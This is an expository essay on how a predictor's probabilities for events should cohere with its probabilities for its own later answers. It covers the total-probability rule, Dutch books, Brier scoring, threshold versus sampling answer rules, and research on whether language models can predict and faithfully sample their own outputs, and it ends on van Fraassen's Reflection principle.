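# How a predictor's probabilities for events and for its own answers should fit together

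## What is being asked when a predictor estimates its own answers?

Most probability forecasts concern something outside the forecaster, such as rain or an election. But a forecaster can also make a self-prediction, which is a probability for what she herself will say tomorrow. Formal epistemologists, who study rational belief using mathematics, ask how self-predictions ought to fit together with ordinary forecasts, and researchers now ask the same kind of question about language models.

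Suppose an editor calls a political forecaster on Monday about a bill that parliament will vote on later in the week. He asks how likely the bill is to pass, and she says 60%. He will call again on Tuesday for a plain "yes" or "no" on whether it will pass, so he also asks how likely she is to say "yes" then. She says 80%. Finally, he asks how likely the bill is to pass if she does say "yes", and she says 70%.

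She can reasonably be surer that she will say "yes" than that the bill will pass. The party whips will publish a headcount on Monday night, and she thinks there is an 80% chance it will look good and a 20% chance it will look bad. If it looks good, she will put the bill's chances at 70% and say "yes". If it looks bad, she will put them at 20% and say "no".

| Symbol | Meaning | Her value on Monday |
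|---|---|---|
| E | the event: the bill passes | |
| Y | the answer: she says "yes" on Tuesday | |
| p | P(E), the probability of the event | 0.60 |
| q | P(Y), her self-prediction | 0.80 |
| r1 | P(E given Y) | 0.70 |
| r0 | P(E given not Y) | 0.20 |

The last two are conditional probabilities. The probability of E given Y is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability that Y holds:

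P(E given Y) = P(E and Y) / P(Y)

In 100 weeks like this one, she would say "yes" in 80 and the bill would pass in 56 of those, so r1 is 56/80, or 0.70. She would say "no" in the other 20 and the bill would pass in 4 of those, so r0 is 4/20, or 0.20. The bill would pass in 60 weeks altogether, so p is 60/100, or 0.60. The total-probability rule is the general form of that sum. This definition of r1 and r0 divides by the probability of the answer, so a forecaster who is certain to say "yes" has no r0. The value of r1 reflects what her "yes" would indicate about the bill and does not imply that saying "yes" would help it pass.

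### Credence, coherence and accuracy

A report is the number the forecaster states, such as the 60% that the editor hears. Her credence is the probability she assigns to the bill passing, whether or not she states it. The two can differ, as when a forecaster with a credence of 0.6 reports 0.9 to sound decisive. An "answer" can be either a report or a bare "yes" or "no".

Coherence constrains how credences fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* starts from a set of possibilities of which exactly one must be true. The credences in these possibilities can't be negative and must sum to 1, and the credence in any claim must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where that claim is true. The forecaster has four possibilities, since the bill can pass or fail and she can say "yes" or "no". Her credences in the four are 0.56, 0.24, 0.04 and 0.16,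 which sum to 1. Her r1 and r0 must also agree with the ratio above.

The best-known argument for coherence uses bets, and the same encyclopedia entry has a two-bet example that also applies to the bill. Suppose a less careful colleague has a credence of 0.75 that the bill will pass and 0.30 that it will fail. If his credences set the prices he considers fair, he will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the bill passes, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it fails. He has spent $105, but exactly one ticket will pay out, so he loses $5 whether or not the bill passes. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each fair by the person's own probabilities but together guaranteeing a loss.

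Anyone whose betting prices break the probability axioms is open to a Dutch book. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse, that nobody can make such a book against prices that obey the axioms, given suitable limits on which bets count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes both results and gives reasons for caution about them. The colleague can decline to bet, and if both bets are reversed, the same bad prices give him a sure gain of $5. The loss is therefore more useful as a sign of inconsistency than as a threat, because his two prices value a pair of tickets at $105 when the pair is plainly worth $100.

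Coherence alone does not make a forecaster good, since credences of 0.01 and 0.99 are as coherent as 0.60 and 0.40. Calibration depends on outcomes. In an example from *Proper Scoring Rules*, a calibrated forecaster who announces a 90% chance of snow on many days gets snow on 90% of those days. Real forecasts can be far from calibrated. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 forecasts of rain and found that it had rained on only half of the occasions with a forecast of 0.80 or more. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast can be uninformative. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days they will need an umbrella.

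A scoring rule attaches a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is in. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a proper rule as one under which a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by reporting what she really believes, and a strictly proper rule as one under which no other report does as well. The standard example is the Brier score. For a report x, the penalty is (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it does not, so a report of 0.6 costs 0.16 if the bill passes and 0.36 if it fails. (Brier's own version added the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles these figures.) To see why honesty pays, take a forecaster with credence p who reports x. Her expected penalty is

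p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on x, and the first is zero only when x equals p. If the predictor's credence is 0.6, an honest report of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.24, while a report of 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.33. This assumes that the report does not affect the probability of the event, but publishing a forecast may change it.

The score applies to self-predictions as well. If the forecaster says "yes" on Tuesday, her 0.8 costs her 0.04. (She could also get that down to zero by predicting "yes" with certainty and then saying it, an escape that weather forecasters lack.)

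### From a credence to an answer

We can't judge whether 80% is a sensible value for q without knowing the forecaster's answer rule, the procedure she uses to turn a credence into an answer. If the headcount looked good and her credence on Tuesday is 0.7, she might state "70%". She might instead answer "yes" because 0.7 is above a threshold of one half. Or she might sample, drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and saying "yes" if it falls below 0.7.

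With a threshold, credences of 0.7 and 0.99 both produce a "yes", whereas with sampling, a credence of 0.7 produces a "no" three times in ten. So changing the rule changes q even when p stays the same. On Monday the forecaster was 80% sure of a good count, so if she plans to use the threshold, q is 0.80. If she plans to sample, q is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60, the same as p. If she plans to state a number, she will not say "yes", so the editor should instead ask how likely she is to report "70%", and the answer is 80%.

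A forecaster who applies a threshold is deterministic, in that the same credence always leads to the same answer. Her q on Monday still lies between 0 and 1, because she does not know what the headcount will show. Even without a headcount, she could be uncertain in the same way if she did not fully know how her own mind worked. A forecaster who samples is also uncertain about the draw, even if she knows her own credence perfectly.

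The distinction between a deterministic predictor and one that samples depends partly on how we describe the system. A language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Heads or Tails* (2025) pairs the model with a sampling function, which takes these probabilities and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a single token. Together, the model and sampling function are a deterministic function from text to text if the random numbers are fixed in advance, and a sampler otherwise.

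### Four kinds of question about oneself

The editor's second question was about a later answer. New information can arrive before that answer, as the headcount does, or the predictor may just have more time to think. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a version with no new information. The model receives an ethical dilemma with two options and has to predict, without writing out any reasoning, which option it will choose after reasoning. The principle called Reflection concerns how far the credences one expects to have later should constrain one's present ones.

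He could instead have asked about her present credence: "Do you, right now, think this bill more likely than not to pass?" The correct answer depends directly on her credence, with no headcount involved, but the question is trivial only for someone with perfect access to her own opinions.

A question can also be about the answer it asks for. One example is "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If the predictor says "yes", she has not answered "no", so her answer is wrong. If she says "no", she has done what she denied she would do, so that answer is wrong too. She has no correct answer to give, however good her credences are.

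A predictor can also estimate her answer to a question that nobody has asked her and perhaps nobody will. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, built their tests of language models around such cases. Their prompt opens with "Suppose you were asked the following", quotes another prompt, and asks for some property of the response, such as its second character. They then ran the quoted prompt on its own and checked the prediction against the response. They asked for a property because a model asked for the whole response could ignore the preamble and just answer the quoted prompt. The prediction can also be a probability. If a model would respond "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should give a probability of 70% to the second letter being "a".

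The editor's remaining question is about r1, which is a probability of the bill passing, with her answer only as a supposition. The question is easy to confuse with a hypothetical self-question because both contain an "if".

### The chance of an answer and the number a model states

"The probability that a language model answers 'yes'" can mean a chance, which is the share of answers that would be "yes" if someone ran the same prompt many times. It can also mean the number the model outputs when asked how likely it is to answer "yes".

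The chance of an answer depends on settings as well as on the model. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) treats an output as one run of a random process that starts at the prompt, and describes how two common settings, temperature and top-p, change the probabilities in that process. A temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, while top-p discards the least likely tokens. Suppose a model gives "yes" 0.8 and "no" 0.2 at a temperature of 1. The chance of "yes" drops to 0.67 at a temperature of 2 and rises to 0.94 at 0.5. It is 1 at a temperature of 0, because the software then always takes the most likely token. If the model writes out reasoning first, the chance of "yes" becomes an average over all the reasoning it might have written. Naphade and colleagues estimated that average from ten runs, using the probabilities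 of the two options at the end of each run.

None of these chances is automatically the model's p. If the token "yes" has a probability of 0.8 after the question "Will the bill pass?", that is a fact about Y. It is also the model's credence in E only if the model answers by sampling from its credence. Assuming this is risky, because current chat models sample badly even when the prompt states the exact distribution to sample from.

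Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to output A with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.30. In 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1, it output A every time. When they asked it in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. When they swapped the two probabilities, it output B every time, so the instruction affected which letter it chose but did not produce the requested split. Raising the temperature could not fix this, because for some of their targets a 70/30 split would have required a temperature near 17, and the interface allows at most 2.

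Some of the trouble comes from instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In three families of small open models, the average distance between the outputs and the target (0 for a perfect match, 1 at worst) was about 0.2 before that training and between 0.34 and 0.54 after it. Newer and larger models have the problem too. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemini and Qwen3 models described the target distribution well in their written reasoning but then failed to sample from it correctly. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), ten of eleven models passed none of the tests when they had to produce each sample without seeing the others.

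The experiments did not test GPT-4o's self-knowledge. Jang and colleagues gave the model 0.70 as a target in the prompt and did not ask it to forecast its own outputs. If they had asked how often it would output A, the correct answer would have been 1.00. An answer of "0.70" would have described the model's instructions rather than its behaviour.

To test self-prediction, a researcher needs the model's stated number and its behaviour for the same question. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gets the stated number by asking a model to predict its own outcome on that same question, in one call at a temperature of 0. It also predicts behaviour by sampling. An auxiliary model turns the description of a situation into 25 scripted scenarios, the model under test plays each of them twice, and a grader counts how often it takes the action. The stated number is also an output that varies over repeated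 calls, and a single call at a temperature of 0 hides that variation.

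## Which rules link the probability of an event to the probability of an answer?

On Monday the forecaster put the bill's chances at 0.60 and gave three more numbers involving her own answer. She could not have picked all four freely, because the probability axioms tie them together. On Tuesday she will either say "yes" or not, so the bill can pass in two ways that exclude each other:

P(E) = P(E and Y) + P(E and not Y)

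By the definition of conditional probability, the first term is P(Y) times P(E given Y), and the second is P(not Y) times P(E given not Y). In the symbols used earlier,

p = q·r1 + (1 − q)·r0

This is the total-probability rule for a predictor's own answer. It makes p a weighted average of r1 and r0, so p must lie between them. If she had given the bill 60% overall, 70% if she said "yes" and 65% if she said "no", the editor could have objected without asking for q. He can also calculate q from the other three numbers, as (p − r0)/(r1 − r0), unless r1 and r0 are equal. In that case, she learns nothing about the bill from her answer, and q can have any value.

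The identity is a standard result in probability and would also hold if Y were "it rains on Tuesday". *Latent Coherence* (2026) applies the rule to language models asked in separate calls, but splits the event by unobserved facts about the world. It points out that if a predictor breaks the rule, its answers depend on how someone divides the question. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a predictor that treats "X is true" and "source S asserted X" as different variables, each with its own probability. The rule above follows if the predictor itself is the source and we split the event by its assertion.

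The four numbers must also be based on the same information. If the forecaster gave p on Monday and r1 after seeing the headcount, a mismatch would not show that the forecaster was inconsistent. A language model may get each question in a fresh conversation, but Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, argue that all the prompts still concern one set of possible worlds. Coherent credences about related prompts must therefore come from a single probability function.

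### Why p and q need not be equal

The probability that a bill will pass need not equal the probability that a forecaster will say "yes". Suppose that for next month's bill she gives p = 0.70 for the bill passing, q = 0.90 for saying "yes", r1 = 0.75 for it passing if she says "yes", and r0 = 0.25 for it passing if she says "no". In 1,000 such cases, she would say "yes" in 900, and the bill would pass in 675 of those. She would say "no" in the other 100, and it would pass in 25 of them. That makes 700 passes, which matches p, so the four probabilities are coherent.

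The gap comes from her mistakes. In those 1,000 weeks she would say "yes" wrongly 225 times and "no" wrongly 25 times, and the difference of 200 is the gap between 900 and 700. In general, q − p is the probability of a mistaken "yes" minus the probability of a mistaken "no", so q equals p only if the predictor expects to make both mistakes equally often.

The same four numbers also determine her probability of answering correctly, which is q·r1 + (1 − q)(1 − r0), or 0.75. Researchers often ask language models for this probability directly, and *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, proposes scoring it against repeated samples of the model's answers to the same question. The editor could also reverse the condition in r1 and ask how likely she is to have said "yes" if the bill passes. To be consistent, she must answer 675/700, or about 0.96. *Evaluating Superhuman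 Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) included this kind of test, based on Bayes' rule, among its checks for AI forecasters. Like the total-probability rule, this test can be applied without knowing what eventually happened.

### A sure loss of 0.135

Now suppose the forecaster raises r1 to 0.90 and leaves the other numbers alone. The right side of the rule becomes 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.835, while p is still 0.70. She gives the bill 70% when the editor asks about it directly, but 83.5% when he calculates it from the probabilities that involve her answer.

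A bookmaker can profit from that gap. He needs a called-off bet, which refunds the buyer if a stated condition fails. A called-off ticket on E given Y, priced at $0.90, pays $1 if she says "yes" and the bill passes, pays nothing if she says "yes" and the bill fails, and refunds the $0.90 if she doesn't say "yes". Her r1 makes that a fair price.

The bookmaker first buys a $1 ticket on E from her for 0.70. He then sells her two called-off tickets, one on E given Y for 0.90 and one on E given not Y for 0.25. Whatever she answers, he refunds one of these two and the other stands. If the bill passes, she owes him $1 on the ticket he bought and he owes her $1 on the one that stands, so his gain or loss depends only on her answer. He gains 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 if she says "yes" and loses 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 if she doesn't.

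To even this out, he sells her 0.65 of a ticket on Y at her own price of 0.90. He collects 0.585 and owes her 0.65 if she says "yes". His gains and losses, in dollars, are then:

| Trade | "Yes", passes | "Yes", fails | "No", passes | "No", fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys E at 0.70 | +0.300 | −0.700 | +0.300 | −0.700 |
| Sells E given Y at 0.90 | −0.100 | +0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| Sells E given not Y at 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.750 | +0.250 |
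| Sells 0.65 of Y at 0.90 | −0.065 | −0.065 | +0.585 | +0.585 |
| Total | +0.135 | +0.135 | +0.135 | +0.135 |

She decides what to say on Tuesday, but she loses 13.5 cents whichever answer she gives. The same construction works for any four numbers. The stake on Y is r1 − r0, and the bookmaker's sure gain is q·r1 + (1 − q)·r0 − p. If the gain is negative, the bookmaker reverses every trade. The gain is zero exactly when the total-probability rule holds.

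Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by this kind of guaranteed profit. They collect a model's forecasts for a set of related events and compute the largest profit that someone betting against those forecasts could guarantee. Doubling every stake doubles the profit, so the measure is meaningful only if the stakes have a common scale.

The bets don't show which of the forecaster's numbers is wrong. She could repair the set by raising p to 0.835, returning r1 to 0.75, or lowering q to about 0.69. Changing r0 alone can't work, because it would have to be −1.1. The editor didn't need r0 to find the problem. With q and r1 both at 0.90, the forecaster gives a probability of 0.81 to a "yes" followed by the bill passing, and that should be no higher than the 0.70 she gives to the bill passing at all.

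### How the answer rule fixes q

The value of q depends, as before, on the forecaster's answer rule and on what she expects her credence to be when she answers. Suppose her credence on Tuesday is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9. Suppose also that she trusts it, so that if she assumes her later credence will be 0.6, she now gives the bill 0.6, and likewise for 0.9. (Whether she has to trust it is the subject of the next section.) Then p is 0.75, whatever answer rule she uses.

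If the predictor says "yes" whenever her credence is above 0.5, she is certain to say it. If her threshold is 0.8, she will say "yes" only when her credence is 0.9, which happens half the time.

If she samples her answer, we assume that the random draw carries no information about the bill, so her answer and the bill's passage are independent given her later credence. With a credence of 0.6, the probability that she says "yes" and the bill passes is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and with a credence of 0.9 it is 0.81. The average of the two is 0.585. Her overall chance of saying "yes" is the average of 0.6 and 0.9, or 0.75, so r1 is 0.585/0.75 = 0.78. The probability that she says "no" and the bill passes is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.165, so r0 is 0.165/0.25 = 0.66. As required, 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.66 equals 0.75, the overall probability that the bill passes.

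| Answer rule | q | r1 | r0 | Chance that her answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" above 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | undefined | 0.75 |
| "Yes" above 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Sampling | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

All three rows describe the same opinion about the same bill. If a predictor trusts her later credence, sampling always makes q equal to p, because her chance of saying "yes" is the average of the credences she might have, which is p. Sampling also makes her answer a noisy indicator of that credence, so r1 and r0 are close together. If she already knew what her credence would be, she would learn nothing about the bill from the sampled answer, and r1 and r0 would both equal p.

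A predictor that only wants to be right as often as possible should use the first rule. Matta and colleagues note that a rational agent with this goal gives the answer it finds most probable, so it answers yes to a yes-or-no question when it thinks the probability of yes is above one half. Such a predictor can be 75% sure of the event and completely sure that it will answer yes.

Some work on language models nevertheless treats the probability of "yes" as the model's credence. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) propose defining a model's credence in a claim by asking it whether the claim is true. The credence is the total probability of replies that agree, divided by the total probability of replies that either agree or disagree. If Y means that the model agrees, given that it either agrees or disagrees, this definition makes the report's p and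 q equal by stipulation. A predictor with a credence of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5 would then count as certain, because it says "yes" every time.

Matta and colleagues instead define credence and the distribution of sampled answers separately. They say that equating the two requires an explicit assumption, "sampling faithfulness", which much of the literature makes without stating it. GPT-4o's failure to produce a 70/30 split on request is a reason not to accept this assumption without evidence. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal et al., 2026) reports that the probabilities implicit in a model's text completions often differ from the known correct ones, in ways that multiple-choice tests miss.

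Training can bring a model closer to being a faithful sampler. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 models on prompts that asked for draws from mathematical distributions. The models then sampled better from kinds of distribution they had not been trained on, though some got worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic. Teaching a model to match a specified distribution does not necessarily make its unprompted "yes" follow its credence about a bill.

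### Several possible reports

If the forecaster will state a number on Tuesday, the rule needs one term for each report she might give:

P(E) = the sum, over every report x, of P(she reports x) × P(E given that she reports x)

Say she is equally likely to report 50% or 90%, but knows that she exaggerates when she is excited. She gives the bill a probability of 0.50 if she reports 50%, and only 0.70 if she reports 90%. Her p must then be 0.60, although her average report will be 70%. These numbers are coherent because the axioms don't require her probability given a report to equal that report.

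The sum has to cover everything the predictor might do, including refusing to answer. Suppose a language model says "yes" with probability 0.4, says "no" with probability 0.2 and refuses with probability 0.4, and that the event has a probability of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3 in the three cases. Then p is 0.32 + 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.48. A researcher who dropped the refusals and rescaled the rest would get 0.60, which is the probability of the event given that the model answers. Comparing that with p would make a coherent model look incoherent. Any other way of dividing up the cases must also cover all of them, including the subpopulations that *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* uses to test whether language models' estimates satisfy the rule.

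### Repeated answers

Whether asking the same predictor again yields more evidence depends on the rule she uses to answer. If she uses a threshold and learns nothing new, her second answer must match her first, so a hundred "yes" answers are worth as much as one. If she samples, she makes a fresh draw each time, and her answers are independent given her credence. But on Monday she doesn't yet know what that credence will be, so the answers are correlated under her current probabilities.

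Take the sampling example again, with two draws from the same later credence. The chance of two "yes" answers is the average of 0.36 and 0.81, or 0.585. Had they been independent from Monday's point of view, it would have been 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. After one "yes", the chance of another is 0.78, because the first has made a credence of 0.9 more likely. The full rule for two answers is:

| Two answers | Probability | Probability that the bill passes |
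|---|---|---|
| "Yes" twice | 0.585 | 0.808 |
| One of each | 0.330 | 0.682 |
| "No" twice | 0.085 | 0.618 |

Weighting the last column by the middle one gives 0.75 again, up to rounding. More answers would reveal more, but only about her credence. The probability of the bill passing can't go above 0.9 however many times she says "yes", because she has no better-informed state for the answers to reveal.

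*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of correlation to measure how much of a model's uncertainty comes from a lack of information. In one example, a model gives heads a probability of 50% either because it has learned that a coin is fair or because it can't tell apart two coins with opposite biases. The two cases differ in the probability the model gives to two heads from the same coin, which is 0.25 if the coin is fair and 0.41 if the possible biases are 0.9 and 0.1.

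They therefore train a model on pairs of responses to the same question, giving it the first response as input when it predicts the second. If the model's predictions already match the true distribution, the first response doesn't help. To measure the remaining uncertainty about an answer's true probability, they multiply the model's probability for that answer by how much that probability rises when the first response was the same answer. Their responses come from an outside process, such as people labelling images, but the formula also works for the forecaster's "yes". It gives 0.75 × (0.78 − 0.75) = 0.0225, which is the variance of a credence that is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9.

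### Predictions of predictions

A predictor can also forecast a forecast. For example, the ethical-dilemma test from Naphade and colleagues required the model to predict the probabilities it would state after reasoning. If the reasoning can lead it to different probabilities, its prediction can at best be an average of them.

The total-probability rule applies at each level. Suppose the editor had called on Sunday, and the forecaster had thought her self-prediction on Monday had a 60% chance of being 0.9 and a 40% chance of being 0.5. If she trusted those self-predictions, her probability on Sunday of saying "yes" on Tuesday would have had to be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

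To finish the calculation, she needs the probability that the bill passes given both her answer and her Monday forecast. She can use the same r1 after either forecast only if the forecast adds no information about the bill beyond her answer. This condition may fail because a "yes" she expected may come with better news about the bill than a "yes" that surprised her.

### What coherence leaves open

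A predictor can follow all the rules so far and still be badly wrong, including about herself. The forecaster can give q = 0.90 every week and never say "yes". As long as her other numbers fit, nobody can make a Dutch book against her, though anyone who notices her habit could win money from her by betting on "no".

The rules also don't require her to trust her own answers. She could put q at 0.90, r1 at 0.25 and r0 at 0.75, which makes p equal to 0.30. She would then treat her own "yes" as evidence that the bill will fail. It would be odd for her to say "yes" given these probabilities, but all four are coherent together.

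She doesn't have to be confident about her answer either. If she answers by comparing her credence with a threshold, coherence requires q to be 0 or 1 only when she is already certain of both the threshold and what that credence will be.

### Do the rules bind a system trained on incoherent text?

Hofweber and colleagues consider the objection that language models shouldn't be held to a standard of coherence. People have reason to be coherent because they are trying to represent a world that contains no contradictions. A language model first learns to continue text, much of it from the internet, where people constantly contradict each other. A model that has learned this text well might be expected to contradict itself, and criticising it for that would be like criticising an accurate transcript of an argument. On this view, the model is arational, meaning that standards of rationality such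 as coherence don't apply to it.

Hofweber and colleagues accept the objection for models that have only learned to predict text. Their reply concerns models with further training that rewards truthful answers, such as training on human ratings. They argue that this training can give a model's internal states the same standard of correctness that beliefs have. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. They assume, without trying to prove it, that the model's states represent the world.

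An argument the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998 explains why a system that aims at truth should have coherent credences. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set gets a better Brier score whatever happens. For example, the less careful colleague from earlier gave 0.75 to the bill passing and 0.30 to it failing. If he moves to 0.725 and 0.275, his total penalty drops from 0.1525 to 0.15125 if the bill passes, and from 1.0525 to 1.05125 if it fails. The improvement is tiny, but he gets it either way, so he has no accuracy-based reason to keep his old numbers.

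The total-probability rule for a predictor's own answers relates p, q, r1 and r0, which are all credences that the forecaster holds on Monday, even though Y happens on Tuesday. Hofweber and colleagues defend norms for credences held at one time, but doubt that norms for updating on evidence yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as a language model's evidence.

The weak point is the link between training and truth because, as the paper acknowledges, human raters reward what they believe to be true, which isn't always what is true. The paper's definition of credence as the share of "yes" replies also raises a difficulty. If a model says "yes" whenever its confidence is above some threshold, that share is a poor measure of how strongly it believes something, and an accuracy argument applied to it may correct the wrong number.

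The training text may also be less incoherent than it seems. "The bill will pass" and "the bill will fail" contradict each other, but "Anna wrote that the bill will pass" and "Ben wrote that it will fail" can both be true. Bengio and colleagues want to convert most training text into statements about who wrote what before their predictor learns from it, and then have the predictor estimate separately whether the underlying claims are true. They set out requirements for this conversion but haven't supplied a finished algorithm.

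A model that has only learned to predict text already has coherent probabilities for its own possible answers. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* explains, the model's probabilities for the next token sum to 1, and multiplying them along a sequence gives a probability distribution over whole texts. The paper adds, "High probability therefore means typical, not correct." Incoherence can arise when the model states numbers for p, q and r1 and we read them as probabilities of the events that p, q and r1 describe.

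One argument for coherence doesn't rely on the model having beliefs. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) shows that a predictor must obey the probability axioms to be calibrated on certain sets of predictions. Suppose the forecaster gives her incoherent numbers for each of 1,000 bills. If q, r1 and r0 all match the observed frequencies, she says "yes" 900 times, and 810 of those bills pass, along with 25 of the other 100. That makes 835 passes, but her p of 0.70 implies 700. At least one of the four numbers must therefore differ from the observed frequency, whether the numbers come from a person, a language model or a spreadsheet.

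The argument needs calibration on all four questions. Matta and colleagues describe a model that states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, like the forecaster who says "30%" every morning. If that accuracy is 60%, the model will give 60% to each of two answers that can't both be right.

So anyone who wants to use a model's numbers together as probabilities has a reason to want them coherent, even if the model isn't irrational for failing. It is harder to establish whether a particular failure counts as irrationality. Hofweber and colleagues note that a model with both kinds of training faces two standards at once, since it should reproduce its incoherent text and also be truthful. We can't tell from a contradiction alone which standard produced it. They suggest training new models from scratch on artificial text whose degree of incoherence the experimenter controls. They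 report that in early work of this kind, the models' internal probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was.

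## Must a predictor trust the estimates it expects to give later?

The forecaster who was choosing between answer rules trusted her later credence. The probability axioms don't require this trust, but the principle that philosophers call Reflection does. For every credence r that she might have later, it requires

P(E given that her later credence in E is r) = r

By the total-probability rule, her present credence in E is a sum over the credences she might have later. The term for each later credence r is the probability that she will have that credence, multiplied by P(E given that she will have it). Under Reflection, the second factor equals r. Her present credence must therefore equal her expected later credence, which is the average of her possible later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

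Suppose a committee will publish its view of a budget overnight. A forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that her credence in the budget passing will be 0.3 by morning, a 50% chance that it will be 0.5 and a 30% chance that it will be 0.8. Her credence now should be (0.2 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.55. She is certain to change her mind, since none of the three values is 0.55, but her expected change is zero. If she said 0.70 now, she would expect to come down 15 points overnight, which would raise the question of why she hadn't already lowered her estimate.

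The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives a starker example in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995). A weather forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain on the 6 p.m. news. But under his own written procedures, any data that might arrive overnight would bring the figure below 20% by the 8 a.m. news. People deciding in the evening whether to take an umbrella want the 6 p.m. figure to be the best available estimate of the 8 a.m. one, and 50% is plainly not the best estimate of a figure that will be below 20%.

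Van Fraassen first argued for Reflection in "Belief and the Will" (1984). He later acknowledged that, unknown to him, the statistician Michael Goldstein had published essentially the same argument for an equivalent principle in 1983.

### A Dutch book over two days

The 1984 argument was a Dutch book with bets at two different times. Suppose that on Monday the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that on Tuesday she will put the probability of a bill passing at 0.8. She suspects that lobbyists will have talked her into some of that confidence, so on Monday her probability that the bill will pass, given that her Tuesday estimate is 0.8, is only 0.6.

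Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets out the bets for the general case. With these numbers, the bookmaker proceeds as follows:

1. On Monday he buys a called-off ticket from her for $0.60. She owes him $1 if her Tuesday credence is 0.8 and the bill passes, and she refunds the price if her credence is anything else.
2. Also on Monday, he sells her 0.2 of a ticket on "my credence will be 0.8" at her own price of 0.50. He collects 10 cents and owes her 20 cents if her credence does turn out to be 0.8.
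3. On Tuesday, if her credence is 0.8, he sells her an ordinary ticket on the bill for $0.80, which she now considers fair. If her credence is anything else, he does nothing.

His gains and losses, in dollars, are:

| Trade | Credence 0.8, passes | Credence 0.8, fails | Any other credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the called-off ticket at 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Sells 0.2 of "credence 0.8" at 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
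| Sells the bill at 0.80 on Tuesday | −0.20 | +0.80 | no trade |
| Total | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

In general, his sure gain is the probability she now gives to her later credence being r, multiplied by the gap between r and her current credence in the event given that her later credence will be r. The method works only if that probability is positive.

The forecaster's Monday credences can be coherent, because the bookmaker profits only by combining them with a price she accepts on Tuesday. One objection is that she might plan to refuse the Tuesday trade, since she can see the loss coming. Van Fraassen answers with a story about a boy who values one block at three marbles and knows that in a year he will value one marble at three blocks. He trades three marbles for a block today, and a year later he pays nine blocks to get them back. If he is sure he would refuse the second trade, then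 he isn't sure he will value marbles that way, which contradicts the story.

A deeper objection is that beliefs held at different times don't have to agree. The philosopher David Christensen argued in 1991 that believing a claim on Monday and its opposite on Tuesday is no more inconsistent than two people disagreeing. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because nobody can plan or draw inferences over time unless their earlier and later beliefs fit together better than those of two strangers. People must be free to change their minds, but not to adopt a policy of changing them in ways their current beliefs can't support.

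### Sirens, drugs and forgotten dinners

Following Reflection seems to be a mistake for anyone who expects to think less well later. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses knows that his ship will pass the sirens, whose song lures sailors onto the rocks. He now believes that steering towards the rocks would be disastrous, but he expects to believe, once he hears the song, that it would lead to peace and happiness. He shouldn't become any more confident of this now just because he expects to believe it later.

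Christensen imagines a drug called LSQ that gives people a credence of 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take LSQ before tomorrow, you expect your credence tomorrow to be 0.99. Under Reflection, you should therefore already be 99% sure that you can fly. Christensen wrote that obeying the principle in such cases would be "downright stupid".

William Talbott's example, also from 1991, involves only ordinary forgetting, with no drug or irrationality. You are eating spaghetti for dinner. In a year you will have forgotten this meal, but you will remember that you had spaghetti about one night in ten, so your credence that you had it tonight will be 0.10. To follow Reflection, you would have to lower your credence to 0.10 now, even though you can see the spaghetti in front of you.

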